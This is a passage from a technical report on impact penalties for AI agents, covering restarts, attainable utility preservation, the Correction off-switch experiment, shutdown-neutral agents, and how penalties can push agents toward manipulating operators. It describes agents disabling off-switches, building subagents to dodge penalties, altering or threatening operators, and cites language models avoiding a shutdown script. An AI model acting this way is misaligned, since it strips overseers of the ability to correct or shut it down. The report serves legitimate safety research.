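When the successors are harmless, the penalty works as intended. When they are catastrophic, the comparison world is ruined, so a harmless AI has a measured impact about a hundred times larger than a catastrophic one. The AI would therefore get a smaller penalty by acting catastrophically too.

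The argument depends on destroyed worlds looking alike, which is more likely when the description of the world is coarse. Armstrong and Levinstein say that if one of their quantities is the signal on a wire from the Shanghai stock exchange, that wire might be silent or carry noise in a world without an exchange. Two worlds ruined by different AIs might well match on that quantity and many others. But if one AI would fill the world with paperclips and the next would only switch off the power grid, the descriptions would differ and the penalty would be large.

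The argument also doesn't explain why the AIs would all be catastrophic to begin with. If they were all harmless, that would be an equilibrium too. An AI that expects its successors to reason as it does might compare only the case where all are harmless, with an impact of 0, and the case where all are catastrophic, with an impact of 0.009. With μ = 10, the harmless plan then has an advantage of 0.09. This gives only a little protection, because the AI would still prefer a catastrophic plan that added slightly more than 0.09 to the task reward.

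Perhaps the operators would respond to a failure by switching to a safety method that has no impact penalty. The objection then becomes a dilemma. If the other method produces a safe AI, the impact penalty was unnecessary. If it produces an AI that destroys the world, the reference world is a destroyed one, and the penalty again pushes the first AI towards destruction.

The dilemma leaves out some cases. A safe alternative might be slower or more expensive, so the impact penalty would still be useful for saving time or money. The operators might also give up on AI and do the work by hand. And they will rarely be sure whether the other method works. Suppose it leads to a catastrophe with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the same harmless world as the first AI, and that the catastrophic and harmless worlds differ by 0.9. A catastrophic plan then has an impact of 0.81, so the penalty still rules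 it out. But the harmless plan has an impact of 0.09. With μ = 10, the AI loses 0.9 of the 1 that it can earn, because its plan leads to a world without a catastrophe that other people might have caused.

### Waiting before the next attempt

One reply is that a time delay might be enough. If the operators wait three months after a failed start, the reference world has no restarted or replacement agent during that time, so the penalty covers anything the agent visibly changes in those months. With a failure rate of one in a thousand, the expected delay is only about two hours per agent.

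But an agent can also wait. Suppose it knows that if it fails to start, a similar AI will start three months later. Both AIs could build a device that destroys the world four months after the first AI's starting date. In the actual world, the first AI sets the device, and nothing noticeable happens until it goes off. In the reference world, the second AI starts after three months and has a month to build a device that goes off on the same day. Neither AI has changed the world compared with the one in which it never ran.

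This is harder to carry out than an ordinary catastrophe, because the first AI has to predict when its successor will start and which date it will choose, and keep the device from affecting any measured quantity for months. A longer or unpredictable delay makes this harder, but it doesn't remove the incentive, and a sufficiently capable agent may still succeed. The designers must also actually be willing to wait. If an accurate agent expects them to find a loose connector, lose patience and restart it after a week, its reference world will include only a week without a running AI.

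### Causes that make no difference

Philosophers have argued about this structure for decades. David Lewis, whose theory of causation dominated much of the debate, started from the idea that a cause makes a difference, in that the effect would not have happened without it. Overdetermination makes this idea difficult to apply. If two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot would have been fatal, the victim would have died without either one of the shots, so neither shot made a difference.

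The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) distinguishes this from preemption, in which one cause acts first and the other never takes effect. For example, two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other sees her shoot and holds his fire. The dictator would have died even without her shot, but hardly anyone doubts that she killed him. Lewis thought that a theory of causation had to get preemption right, but that it didn't have to account for simultaneous shots because people have no clear judgement about them.

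Restarts are cases of preemption, because the operators start a second agent only if the first has failed. The two AIs that share a task are also a case of preemption, since each would take over the other's work only if the other stopped. Two AIs that both carried out the whole task at once would be like the simultaneous shots. So there is good reason to say that an agent that takes over the steel industry caused the takeover, even though a copy would have done the same.

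Lewis's first remedy was to follow the chain of events from cause to effect. Once the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already held his fire, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. Similarly, by the time an agent has posted its cancellation letters, the operators have often seen it running and have no reason to start another. The remedy fails if the backup is already under way. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If her rock had vanished in mid-air, Billy's would still have broken the bottle a moment later.

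More recent theories hold the backup fixed. Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle, so we ask what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit it. The bottle would have survived, so Suzy's throw broke it. For the agent, we hold fixed that the operators did not start a replacement. We then compare against the quiet reference world, and the measured impact rises from 0.008 back to 0.8.

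This doesn't work for simultaneous causes, because both rocks hit the bottle. Some philosophers therefore hold the other cause at a value it might have had, or at its most normal value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is probably no single, well-defined notion of what is normal. If an agent's operators have automated its restarts, a restart may well be normal.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, apply the idea of holding things fixed to autonomous systems. In one of their examples, a military drone must decide whether to bomb a camp it cannot clearly identify. One of two neighbouring camps holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill them all. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died anyway, so a penalty that compared the number of survivors with the number if the drone had done nothing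 would be zero. If one holds fixed that the rebels killed nobody, the refugees would have lived had the drone not bombed them, so the drone harmed them.

But holding the backup fixed isn't always right. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) subtract a harm penalty from an agent's utility, much as designers subtract an impact penalty, and measure harm relative to a default action. In one of their cases, Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars, which prevents a better thief, Eve, from stealing both. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Most people would say that Alice harms Bob in the first case but not in the second. Yet the same equations describe both cases, so Alice does harm in both if Eve's behaviour is held fixed and in neither if Eve can react.

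Richens and colleagues conclude that we have to decide case by case which kind of harm we are asking about. The designers of an impact penalty usually have to make that choice in advance. A backup that is a copy of the agent resembles the second thief, and the designers have good reason to leave it out of the comparison, because its effects are the ones they are trying to limit. Other reactions should be included. Suppose an AI controls the ventilators in a hospital, and the nurses would take over by hand if it stopped. In a reference world without the nurses, the patients would die, so the AI would have an enormous measured impact for keeping them alive.

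## Expected shutdown and the penalty on staying active

Designers may also want to keep shutdown in the reference world. If the operators would shut down an idle agent, staying active is a change compared with doing nothing, and penalizing that change can discourage the agent from escaping shutdown. Turner and colleagues relied on this when they designed their impact penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP).

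### What AUP measures

AUP measures how much an action changes what the agent could achieve. Besides the agent's real task, the designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. For each of these goals, the agent estimates a Q-value, written Q(s, a). This is the total reward it could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. The agent never has to pursue the auxiliary goals. It only uses their Q-values to compare an action with the no-op, ∅:

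Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The penalty adds up the changes across all the auxiliary goals. Suppose the factory robot has two of them, painting and packing, and after a no-op it could still earn 100 from painting and 60 from packing. If it spills some paint, it could earn only 70 from painting, so the penalty is 30. If it picks up a master key to the storerooms, it could earn 110 from painting and 75 from packing, so the penalty is 25.

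Q-values come in arbitrary units, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total that the agent could achieve after a no-op:

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the reward for the real task and λ does the same job as μ and β in the earlier formulas. With λ = 0.67, spilling the paint costs the robot 0.67 × 30/160, or about 0.13. Loosely speaking, designers should choose a larger λ the more they suspect that R is wrong.

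The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designers want. Turner and colleagues drew them at random in their experiments, and as few as five were enough. Random goals can work because a single event often affects many goals at once, and shutdown affects nearly all of them. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that, in a range of settings, most reward functions have a best policy that avoids deactivation. So whichever auxiliary goals the designers draw, most of the Q-values will probably drop sharply if the agent is off.

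### Why gains count as well as losses

Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability measure penalizes only losses, so the robot would receive no penalty for the master key. AUP also penalizes gains, which seems odd at first, since nobody minds if an agent gets better at pursuing the right goal.

Turner and colleagues give a reason for penalizing gains as well as losses that involves the operators. An agent can be corrected only if it can still pursue the right goal and people can still make the correction. Suppose an agent predicts that its operators will shut it down if it does nothing. It can't earn any reward for its task once it is off, so it has a reason to avoid them, for example by hiding in the factory. Hiding increases every auxiliary Q-value compared with shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to it.

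When AUP uses the absolute value of changes in Q-values, it heavily penalises an agent that hides to avoid shutdown. It also discourages the agent from switching itself off when it would otherwise have kept running, because its Q-values would then fall. Turner and colleagues want an agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it, and AUP encourages this by penalising any large departure from what would have happened to an idle agent.

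AUP's disadvantage is that it ignores why the idle agent would have stopped. A robot that plugs itself in before its battery runs out is penalized about as much as one that hides from the operators. Designers could avoid this by defining the no-op to include routine charging, but they would have to anticipate that and every other harmless way for a robot to keep itself running.

### One step of inaction is too short

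Counting gains is not enough if the agent compares its action with a single step of inaction. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. The agent is switched off permanently unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. With the discount factor from their experiments, 0.996, the example works out as follows.

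- If the agent disables the switch immediately, it stays on forever. The auxiliary goal is then worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250.
- If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next. Turner and colleagues put the value of this at γ/(1 − γ) = 249.
- If it is off, the goal is worth 0.

The one-step comparison is between 250 and 249, so the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. If the comparison were with shutdown, it would be between 250 and 0, and the penalty would be 250. After scaling, with λ = 0.67, the agent loses about 0.003 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. Strictly speaking, even the penalty of 1 is too high, because the agent is on while it waits and should get the reward for that step too, which would make the difference zero.

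The problem arises because the Q-value Q(s, ∅) is what the agent could get if it did nothing for one step and then pursued the auxiliary goal as well as possible. The best way to pursue almost any goal is to disable the switch, so the supposedly inactive reference world contains an agent that waits one step and then disables it, which is what the designers want to prevent. According to the blog post *Attainable Utility Preservation*, people who talk about inaction don't mean "wait a millisecond" and then see what the agent can achieve.

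Rollouts fix this by extending the inactivity. In the post's version, the agent compares disabling the switch and then waiting four steps with waiting five steps, and it calculates the auxiliary Q-values only at the end of each simulation. By then, the agent that disabled the switch is still on and could earn 250, while the agent that only waited is off and can earn nothing, so the penalty is correctly 250.

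### The Correction experiment

Turner and colleagues tested this in a grid level called Correction, which has about 19 states. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, but the episode ends if it doesn't disable the off-switch by touching it within two steps. An indicator turns yellow one step before the shutdown and red when it happens. The agent can't reach the goal in two steps, so it has to either disable the switch or be shut down before it gets there. The best outcome is to allow the shutdown and fail at the task, because the researchers recorded a hidden penalty of 2 for disabling the switch. An agent that disabled it and reached the goal scored −1, while one that allowed the shutdown scored 0.

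By default, each AUP agent had 30 random auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.67. Model-free AUP learned the Q-values in 6,000 practice episodes, making only random moves in the first 4,000. The AUP agents that plan ahead used these Q-values with a perfect model of the level and nine-step rollouts. Two of the seven agents compared left the switch alone.

| Agent | How it measures impact | Disabled the switch? | Reason |
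|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Gains and losses, against inaction from the current step on | No | The idle agent is off at the end of the rollout, so staying on is a large gain |
| Inaction AUP | Gains and losses, against inaction since the start | No | The agent is off in the reference world |
| Decrease AUP | Losses only, otherwise like AUP | Yes | Staying on is not a loss |
| Relative reachability | Lost access to states, against inaction since the start | Yes | Staying on is not a loss |
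| Model-free AUP | Gains and losses, without rollouts | Yes | The agent could still disable the switch after one idle step |
| Starting state AUP | Gains and losses, against the starting state | Yes | At the start, the agent was on and could still disable the switch |
| Standard | No penalty | Yes | It has to disable the switch to reach the goal |

Inaction AUP did worse than AUP in another level, where it had an incentive to undo its own good work. But in Correction, both agents compare the active agent with one that is off, and both count the difference as impact even though it is a gain. Each of the other five agents doesn't make this comparison, doesn't count gains as impact, or both.

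A rough calculation, ignoring discounting and the small penalties for moving around, shows why the size of λ matters. The AUP agent is penalized about 0.67 for disabling the switch and another 0.67 for reaching the goal, because the episode then ends and it can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The total penalty of 1.34 exceeds the reward of 1, so the agent lets the shutdown happen. Model-free AUP incurs almost no penalty for disabling the switch, so it disables it and reaches the goal for a net gain of about 0.33. According to Turner and colleagues, that agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. But at that point the goal is no longer worth reaching, so the agent has no reason to disable the switch.

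By the same calculation, the AUP agent would also disable the switch if λ were below about 0.5, or if the goal were worth 2 instead of 1. The penalty discourages the agent from escaping shutdown, but a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh it.

The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism but weak evidence about real operators, because the planning agents knew exactly when the shutdown would come and no person had to notice anything or decide what to do. Later, larger experiments don't help much here. The blog post also describes AUP agents that learned to leave existing patterns undisturbed in SafeLife, a benchmark with complex, randomly generated levels. Those agents had no model and used no rollouts, so they resemble the agent that disabled the switch in Correction.

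In Correction, the penalty discourages the agent from disabling its off-switch only because the reference world includes the shutdown. In a quiet reference world, nobody would shut down the idle agent. It would stay on whether or not it disabled the switch, so disabling the switch would count as no impact. This makes it hard to use a single rule for operators' reactions. Ignoring restarts can let the penalty apply to an agent that takes over the steel industry, but ignoring shutdowns as well will keep it from applying to an agent that disables its own off-switch.

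### When the operators shut down an agent because it is idle

The shutdown in Correction runs on a timer, so an agent that wandered around without touching the switch would be off after two steps, just like an idle one. Real operators may instead shut an agent down because it has stopped working, in which case any activity delays the shutdown. The following calculation uses a variation on Correction invented for this report.

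Suppose the operators shut the agent down once it has done nothing for k steps in a row, and the agent has been active until now. It evaluates an action by simulating two futures of n steps each. In one, it does nothing throughout. In the other, it takes the action and then does nothing for the remaining n − 1 steps. Two auxiliary goals give rewards only while the agent is on. One gives 1 per step for being on, and the other gives 1 per step for having an intact vase nearby. With γ = 0.996, each goal is worth 250 to an agent that is on and has the vase, for a total of 500.

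The table gives the unscaled penalty for a harmless action (straightening a shelf), for breaking the vase, and for permanently disabling the off-switch.

| Length of the rollout | Straighten a shelf | Break the vase | Disable the off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter than k | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Exactly k | 500 | 250 | 500 |
| Longer than k | 0 | 0 | 500 |

If the rollout is shorter than k, the simulation ends before the operators react. The agent is on in both futures, so the penalty for the vase is right, but the agent gets no penalty for disabling the switch. An agent that acts once a second and looks nine steps ahead would have this problem if its operators took a minute to notice it was idle.

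If the rollout is exactly k steps long, the idle agent has just been shut down at the end of it, while an agent that straightened a shelf first has one step left before shutdown. Straightening the shelf therefore counts as escaping shutdown. Breaking the vase has a smaller penalty than straightening the shelf, because an agent without a vase is closer to an agent that is off and can't use the vase either. With λ = 0.67, every harmless action is penalized by 0.67, so the penalties for a two-action task total 1.34, which is more than a reward of 1.

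If the rollout is longer than k, both futures end in shutdown unless the agent has disabled the switch. An agent that is off can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty is the same whether the vase is whole or the factory has burned down. The agent is then penalized only for disabling the switch.

No single rollout length gives the right result for all three actions. Turner and colleagues found that the length didn't affect their results as long as the rollout was long enough for the relevant events to happen, but in the level they used, touching the switch permanently prevents the shutdown. When any action postpones the shutdown for a while, one more step can change the penalty from 500 to 0.

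Designers could run two rollouts, one shorter than k steps and one longer, and use the larger penalty. In this example, the penalties would be 0 for the shelf, 250 for the vase and 500 for the switch, which is what the designers want. This method would still miss slow damage that appears only after k steps, because the short rollout ends too early and the agent is already off in the long one.

The agent will usually be unsure about k, which makes the jumps less abrupt. Suppose it considers every value from 1 to 20 equally likely and uses a nine-step rollout. If it averages the Q-values over these possibilities before comparing them, the penalties are 25 for the shelf, 150 for the vase and 225 for the switch. They are again in the right order, but those for the vase and the switch are about half what they should be, and the agent incurs a small penalty for harmless work.

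Pausing also changes the penalty. Suppose k is 12, the rollout has nine steps, and the agent has already been idle for three steps, perhaps because it was waiting for a delivery. Nine more idle steps would bring the total to twelve, so the simulation now includes the shutdown. Three steps ago, the agent could have straightened a shelf without penalty, but the same action now has a penalty of 500. An agent that foresees this will keep moving a little, even when waiting would be more sensible.

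### Protecting the switch with a separate term

These difficulties arise because one penalty has to limit damage and also protect the off-switch. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, separates the two tasks. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms, with weights that fall steeply enough for the safety terms to outweigh the task:

1. waiting for the human's decision instead of acting first or shutting itself down,
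2. keeping the off-switch as likely to work as before,
3. sending only true messages,
4. having a low impact, measured with a version of AUP,
5. doing the task.

In the fourth term, the agent compares its beliefs about the world after its action with its beliefs before it. The no-op is only a reference point, not an action the agent can choose. By definition it leaves the world as it is, so the operators have no time to notice an idle agent, and their reaction never enters the calculation. Leaving it out doesn't weaken the off-switch, because the first two terms protect it. Nayebi proves that in a single-round model, the best policy is always to wait for the human and leave the switch working.

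This arrangement removes the dependence on k, but the designers must specify what the off-switch is and how the agent can tell that it works. Turner and colleagues' agent needed no such description, since random goals were enough to make shutdown stand out. Like the starting-state baseline, a reference world in which nothing changes may also lead the agent to count changes it didn't cause as its own impact.

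### Agents that ignore the chance of shutdown

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The second requirement is close to what Turner and colleagues wanted from AUP. Thornley's theorems suggest that agents satisfying some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing, even when doing so hinders their other goals.

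His proposed solution lets the agent prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long before shutdown. In practice, such an agent should choose as if it could not affect when its operators shut it down.

For example, suppose a purchasing agent earns 3 points if its operators shut it down today and 10 if they wait until tomorrow. The probability that they do it today is 0.9, but the agent could give up 1 point to reduce that to 0.1 by blocking them. Leaving them alone is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7 points on average, and blocking them is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3, so an ordinary agent blocks them. Thornley's agent ignores the probabilities of shutdown and compares the results for each date separately. Blocking leaves it with 2 points instead of 3 if the shutdown comes today, and 9 instead of 10 if the shutdown comes tomorrow. Blocking is worse in both cases, so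 the agent leaves the operators alone.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained agents in this way, as Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes. Their agents collect coins on a small grid and can press a button to make the run longer. The researchers measure neutrality by

−Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l),

where Pr(L = l) is the probability that the run has length l. The sum is largest when the agent makes every available length equally likely. The trained agents came close to the maximum, and they also collected nearly as many coins as possible for whatever length they ended up with.

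The same behaviour would look bad in Correction. The agent there fully controls how long the run lasts by disabling the switch or leaving it alone, so a perfectly neutral agent would disable it about half the time, whereas AUP with rollouts never did. The reply is that outside a toy level, an agent can't be sure of either outcome. The operators may fail to shut down an agent that lets them, and they may succeed with one that resists. Both shutdown dates then remain possible whatever the agent does, as in the purchasing example, and the agent has no reason to give anything up in order to resist. This argument only works if resisting requires the agent to give something up. It also doesn't rule out the agent provoking a shutdown. If the purchasing agent can earn an extra point by breaking a spending limit, it will do so even if its operators are then almost certain to shut it down.

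Thorstad objects that neutrality makes an agent give up a lot. He compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail for evasion, and who forgets that paying affects whether he goes to jail. On the grid, the agent can often collect more coins in a longer run, but a neutral agent gives this no weight. If it can collect 1 coin in a short run and 100 in a long one, it will collect about 50 on average, and designers can make the loss as large as they like by adding coins. When the button delays a shutdown that the operators want, the agent has to give up those coins to leave the decision to them. The objection is stronger when nobody minds if the agent runs for longer.

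Thorstad also doubts that this sacrifice is necessary, because there is little evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown in dangerous situations. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading language models avoided a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs so that they could finish a list of maths problems. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% and 2% for two of them but only to 72% for the third, Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, clearer instructions on how to comply eliminated the resistance in all three models they tested. This suggests that the original resistance came partly from confusion over conflicting instructions. The follow-up is less reassuring about agents whose instructions are themselves mistaken, which is the situation impact penalties are meant for.

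Thornley's proposal is attractive for an impact penalty mainly because designers could leave the shutdown out of the reference world. The agent would already have no reason to give anything up to stay on, so the penalty would only have to limit damage. However, designers would have to change the penalty as well as how the agent chooses. If the penalty still compared an active agent with one that is off, it would be 500 for straightening the shelf whenever the rollout was exactly k steps long. Comparing only futures with the same shutdown date would fix this. While the agent is on in both futures, the penalty is 0 for the shelf and 250 for the vase, whatever the value of k.

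Even if an agent is indifferent to how long it runs, its operators may start a copy of it when it is idle. Such restarts and replacements would still make large effects look small.

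## How the penalty can push an agent to influence its operators

An agent that can predict how its operators would react to its idleness may also be able to influence them. The penalty depends on the difference between the actual world and the reference world, in which the agent is idle, so the agent can lower it by changing either one. It can make people act as they would if it were idle, or arrange in advance for the reference world to closely resemble the one its plan would produce.

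### Making people act as if the agent were idle

A powerful AI might complete its task and then alter its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had received the task and not responded. The penalty gives the AI a reason to keep the world on the course it would have taken without the AI, which researchers call a stasis incentive. In a more extreme version, the AI spreads across other galaxies to keep everything there as it would have been.

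If an AI didn't respond, its programmers would mostly look for the fault. If the AI altered them to act as they would in that case, they would therefore spend their time repairing an AI that works. A weaker agent could do something similar. Suppose the operators of the purchasing agent would spend 30 hours looking for a fault if it were idle all week, and the deviation measure includes their working hours. If the agent works well that week, they don't spend those hours searching, and this alone adds 30 to its measured impact. The agent can lower that number by giving them a fault to look for.

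It may not even be clear which world the agent should imitate, because trying to define it can start a regress with no obvious end. A comment on *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* points out that if the operators would replace an idle AI with a similar one, the replacement would also ask what would happen if it did nothing and people tried yet another AI.

In a second thought experiment, an AI cures cancer and the death rate falls. If the death rate is one of the measured quantities, the AI can lower its penalty by causing as many deaths as the cure prevents, even though the cure was meant to reduce deaths. The cure also leads people to notice that they feel better, reduces hospitals' income and increases the population. These changes would not occur in the idle world, so they count as impact even though people welcome or at least accept them.

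Exempting everything that follows from completing the task would exempt too much. Suppose the task is to paint all cars pink, and the AI uses paint made of tiny machines that go on copying themselves. The exemption would cover the machines as well as the surprise of the cars' owners. Designers could exclude the machines by listing which consequences are acceptable, but impact penalties are supposed to make such a list unnecessary.

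The difference can be enormous when the task is to save lives. An example from the same discussion below *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* is an agent that deflects an asteroid. In the idle world the asteroid kills everyone, so whatever people do after the rescue adds to the agent's impact.

Another comment there doubts that such a penalty would lead an agent to put people in stasis, since stasis is itself a large effect. It suggests that the agent might instead avoid influencing people too much, which would be good. This doubt is reasonable if the deviation measure registers the means of control, such as drugs or threats, but less convincing if it registers only what people do, because the controlled people then behave like the people in the idle world.

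### The vase and the pallet

In the simplest version of the problem, an agent undoes its own good work. Turner and colleagues tested this in a grid level called Offset. A conveyor belt carries a vase towards a wall, where it will disappear, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing the vase off the belt. The best outcome is for the agent to rescue the vase and then leave it alone.

In another level, Interference, a pallet moves towards a human and the agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square. The agent should let the pallet through. The agents below all passed one of the levels, but only one passed both.

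| Agent | Reference world | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Stepwise inaction | Passed | Passed |
| Inaction AUP | Inaction since the start | Put the vase back | Passed |
| Relative reachability | Inaction since the start | Put the vase back | Passed |
| Starting state AUP | The starting state | Passed | Stopped the pallet |

The vase is lost in the inaction baseline, so it adds to the penalty for as long as it stays intact. In a similar level designed by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the intact vase adds 1 point to the penalty at each step after its rescue. If the agent rescues it at step 2 and leaves it alone, the penalty totals 18 points. If the agent puts it back on the belt two steps later, the penalty is only about 2 points, and the agent still gets the full 50-point reward.

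An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 in that level. Adding a relative reachability penalty with discounting, measured against inaction since the start, lowered the score to 0. The score stayed high when the penalty counted only permanent losses, because the agent could always put the vase back and so incurred no penalty for taking it off the belt. That exception probably wouldn't help with operators, because once they have seen the agent succeed, it can't easily undo that.

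These results are good evidence that a penalty can give an agent a reason to undo a finished task, but they provide no evidence that an agent would manipulate anyone, because Offset contains no people and the human in Interference doesn't react to the agent.

Undoing an effect is sometimes good. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open a door to go to the store. It should close the door behind it so that strangers can't walk in. The inaction baseline gives it a reason to do so, because the door was never opened in that baseline's reference world, but the stepwise inaction baseline doesn't, because its reference world already contains the open door.

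She therefore suggests keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete. An agent that puts the vase back would then lose its reward. This works for the vase, but the designers of an agent that cures cancer would have to reward the patients' relief and the operators' satisfaction as well as the cure. Otherwise the agent could leave the cure in place and still suppress people's reactions to it.

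She also suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. The task is then already finished in the baseline, and people respond to it there too. But the baseline also includes everything else the agent did before the reward, including any preparations for its next task.

### Limiting reactions before they happen

With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent has no reason to suppress people's reactions after it acts, because people also react to its action in the reference world. But if it uses rollouts, it still considers their reactions before it acts.

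A penalty that counts people's reactions can make the agent choose plans that disturb people less, but it can also make the agent restrict people as part of the plan. Suppose the purchasing agent expects that if it cancels 40 contracts, employees will place 40 replacement orders elsewhere. If those orders count towards its impact, the agent has a reason to lock the ordering system in the same step. Whether it does so depends on whether the measure also counts the lock.

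Designers could leave people's reactions out of the penalty, but then the agent could avoid the penalty by getting people to act for it. If it persuades or threatens a manager into cancelling the contracts, the cancellations count as the manager's doing. The post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* describes a trade-off between this incentive to use people and the incentive to restrict them, which arises when the agent is held responsible for everything they do in response.

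### Setting up a backup in advance

The AI can also change what would happen if it did nothing. Suppose that during its first task, it builds a backup that will take over whenever it stops. Building the backup may have little measured impact, since the two together do only what the AI would have done alone. In the second task, the AI's inaction would make hardly any difference, because the backup would do the work. This is the problem of two AIs that back each other up, except that the AI has created the second one itself.

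The operators can serve as the backup. If the purchasing agent writes them a script that restarts it automatically, a restart becomes more likely in the idle world. The script looks like ordinary good engineering, and the operators may be grateful for it.

Whether the script lowers the penalty depends on the baseline. Suppose the agent installs the script on Monday, the script becomes active on Thursday, and the agent cancels 40 contracts that day. Without the script, nobody would restart an idle agent. With it, an idle agent would be restarted and would cancel 38 contracts soon afterward. Impact is again the difference in the number of cancellations. The table counts each action's effect once.

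| Baseline | Impact of installing the script | Impact of the cancellations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction since Monday | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Stepwise, with one-week rollouts | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Stepwise, with two-day rollouts | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, the agent has done nothing since Monday in the reference world, so the script doesn't exist there. The stepwise baseline includes the script once the agent has installed it. A one-week rollout on Monday includes the restart and the 38 cancellations it leads to, so the agent receives most of the penalty early and gains nothing overall. A two-day rollout on Monday ends before the script becomes active. On Thursday the script is part of the reference world, so the agent isn't penalized for 38 of the cancellations.

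An inaction baseline that resets at the start of each task has the same gap if the agent installs the script in one task and cancels the contracts in the next.

Designers could require the agent to consider how its present actions will affect its later penalties. But an agent that minimizes its impact over several tasks has new reasons to interfere. It might install a system to control the weather during its first task, so that its later actions can't disturb the weather. It might also influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact, so an attempt to prevent the backup could again lead the agent to manipulate its operators.

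### Building a second robot and then doing nothing

Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* extends this with an example in which an agent on a grid earns its reward when any robot first steps on a blue button. The penalty measures how much the agent's actions change its own ability to get a robot onto a red button eight moves away. The parts of a second robot, which Armstrong calls a subagent, lie next to the agent.

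Because the stepwise baseline never penalizes doing nothing, the agent has a loophole:

1. The agent assembles the second robot without changing its own route to the red button, so it receives no penalty.
2. It programs the robot to stand still for two turns and then do whatever the agent wants.
3. It switches the robot on. It could still reach the red button as quickly as before, so there is again no penalty.
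4. From then on, the agent does nothing. The actual world and the reference world are the same at every step, whatever the robot does.

Rollouts partly close this loophole because the simulated futures include what the robot does while the agent is idle. According to *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the robot. The robot then has to leave the agent's access to the red button unchanged.

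But even with an ordinary inaction baseline, the agent can lower its penalty by giving up control over a robot that it built and programmed. Suppose the penalty applies when the agent gets better at reaching the red button. The agent then has to stay away from that button and needs 28 turns to reach the blue one by a long corridor. The robot can take the short route past the red button in 9 turns, because the agent itself doesn't get close. However, the agent must not be able to order the robot onto the red button, since that would count as the agent's own ability.

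Designers can make it harder for the agent to avoid the penalty by building a second robot if they choose auxiliary goals that the robot would be bound to affect. But the agent still benefits whenever building the robot has a smaller penalty than doing the work itself. Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of measurable quantities works better when combined with the inaction baseline, because a change then counts regardless of which robot caused it, and the agent gains nothing by building another.

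Armstrong worked out the robot's instructions by hand, so his examples prove that the loophole exists in a small world, but not that a learning agent would find it. He argues that a capable agent would have many more ways to satisfy such constraints than he did, which is plausible, but these examples don't test it.

With a stepwise baseline and no rollouts, an agent can persuade an operator to carry out a plan, then stop, and receive no penalty for anything the operator does later. With rollouts, the agent receives a penalty when it persuades the operator, provided the simulation runs long enough to include the results.

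### Is it interference to reassure the operators?

Krakovna and colleagues count any departure from the default as interference unless it serves the task, so their test uses only the safety reward, r_aux. The value of a policy π from the initial state s₀ is then

W_π(s₀) = E[r_aux(s₀) + γ · r_aux(s₁) + γ² · r_aux(s₂) + …].

If π′ is the policy of doing nothing, there is an incentive to interfere when some policy π has

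W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀).

In their own method, the safety reward depends on how quickly the agent could complete various possible future tasks. When chance plays no part, a task that would take n steps from the actual state and n′ steps from the idle state contributes the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. An agent that does nothing gets γⁿ′, and no other policy can get more, so the agent gained no extra safety reward by keeping the sushi from the human.

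The definition is harder to apply when idleness alarms people. Suppose the operators of the factory robot will halt production if they find it idle, but a short message from the robot would reassure them. The two possible future tasks are making a batch of goods, which is impossible after a halt, and cleaning the machines, which is quicker because they have already stopped. With γ = 0.9, the tasks have the following values, depending on whether the operators have reacted.

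| Future task | The robot does nothing | The robot reassures the operators |
|---|---|---|
| Make a batch of goods | 0 (impossible) | 0.729 (3 steps) |
| Clean the machines | 0.9 (1 step) | 0.729 (3 steps) |
| Total without a reference world | 0.9 | 1.458 |
| Total with a reference world | 0.9 | 0.729 |

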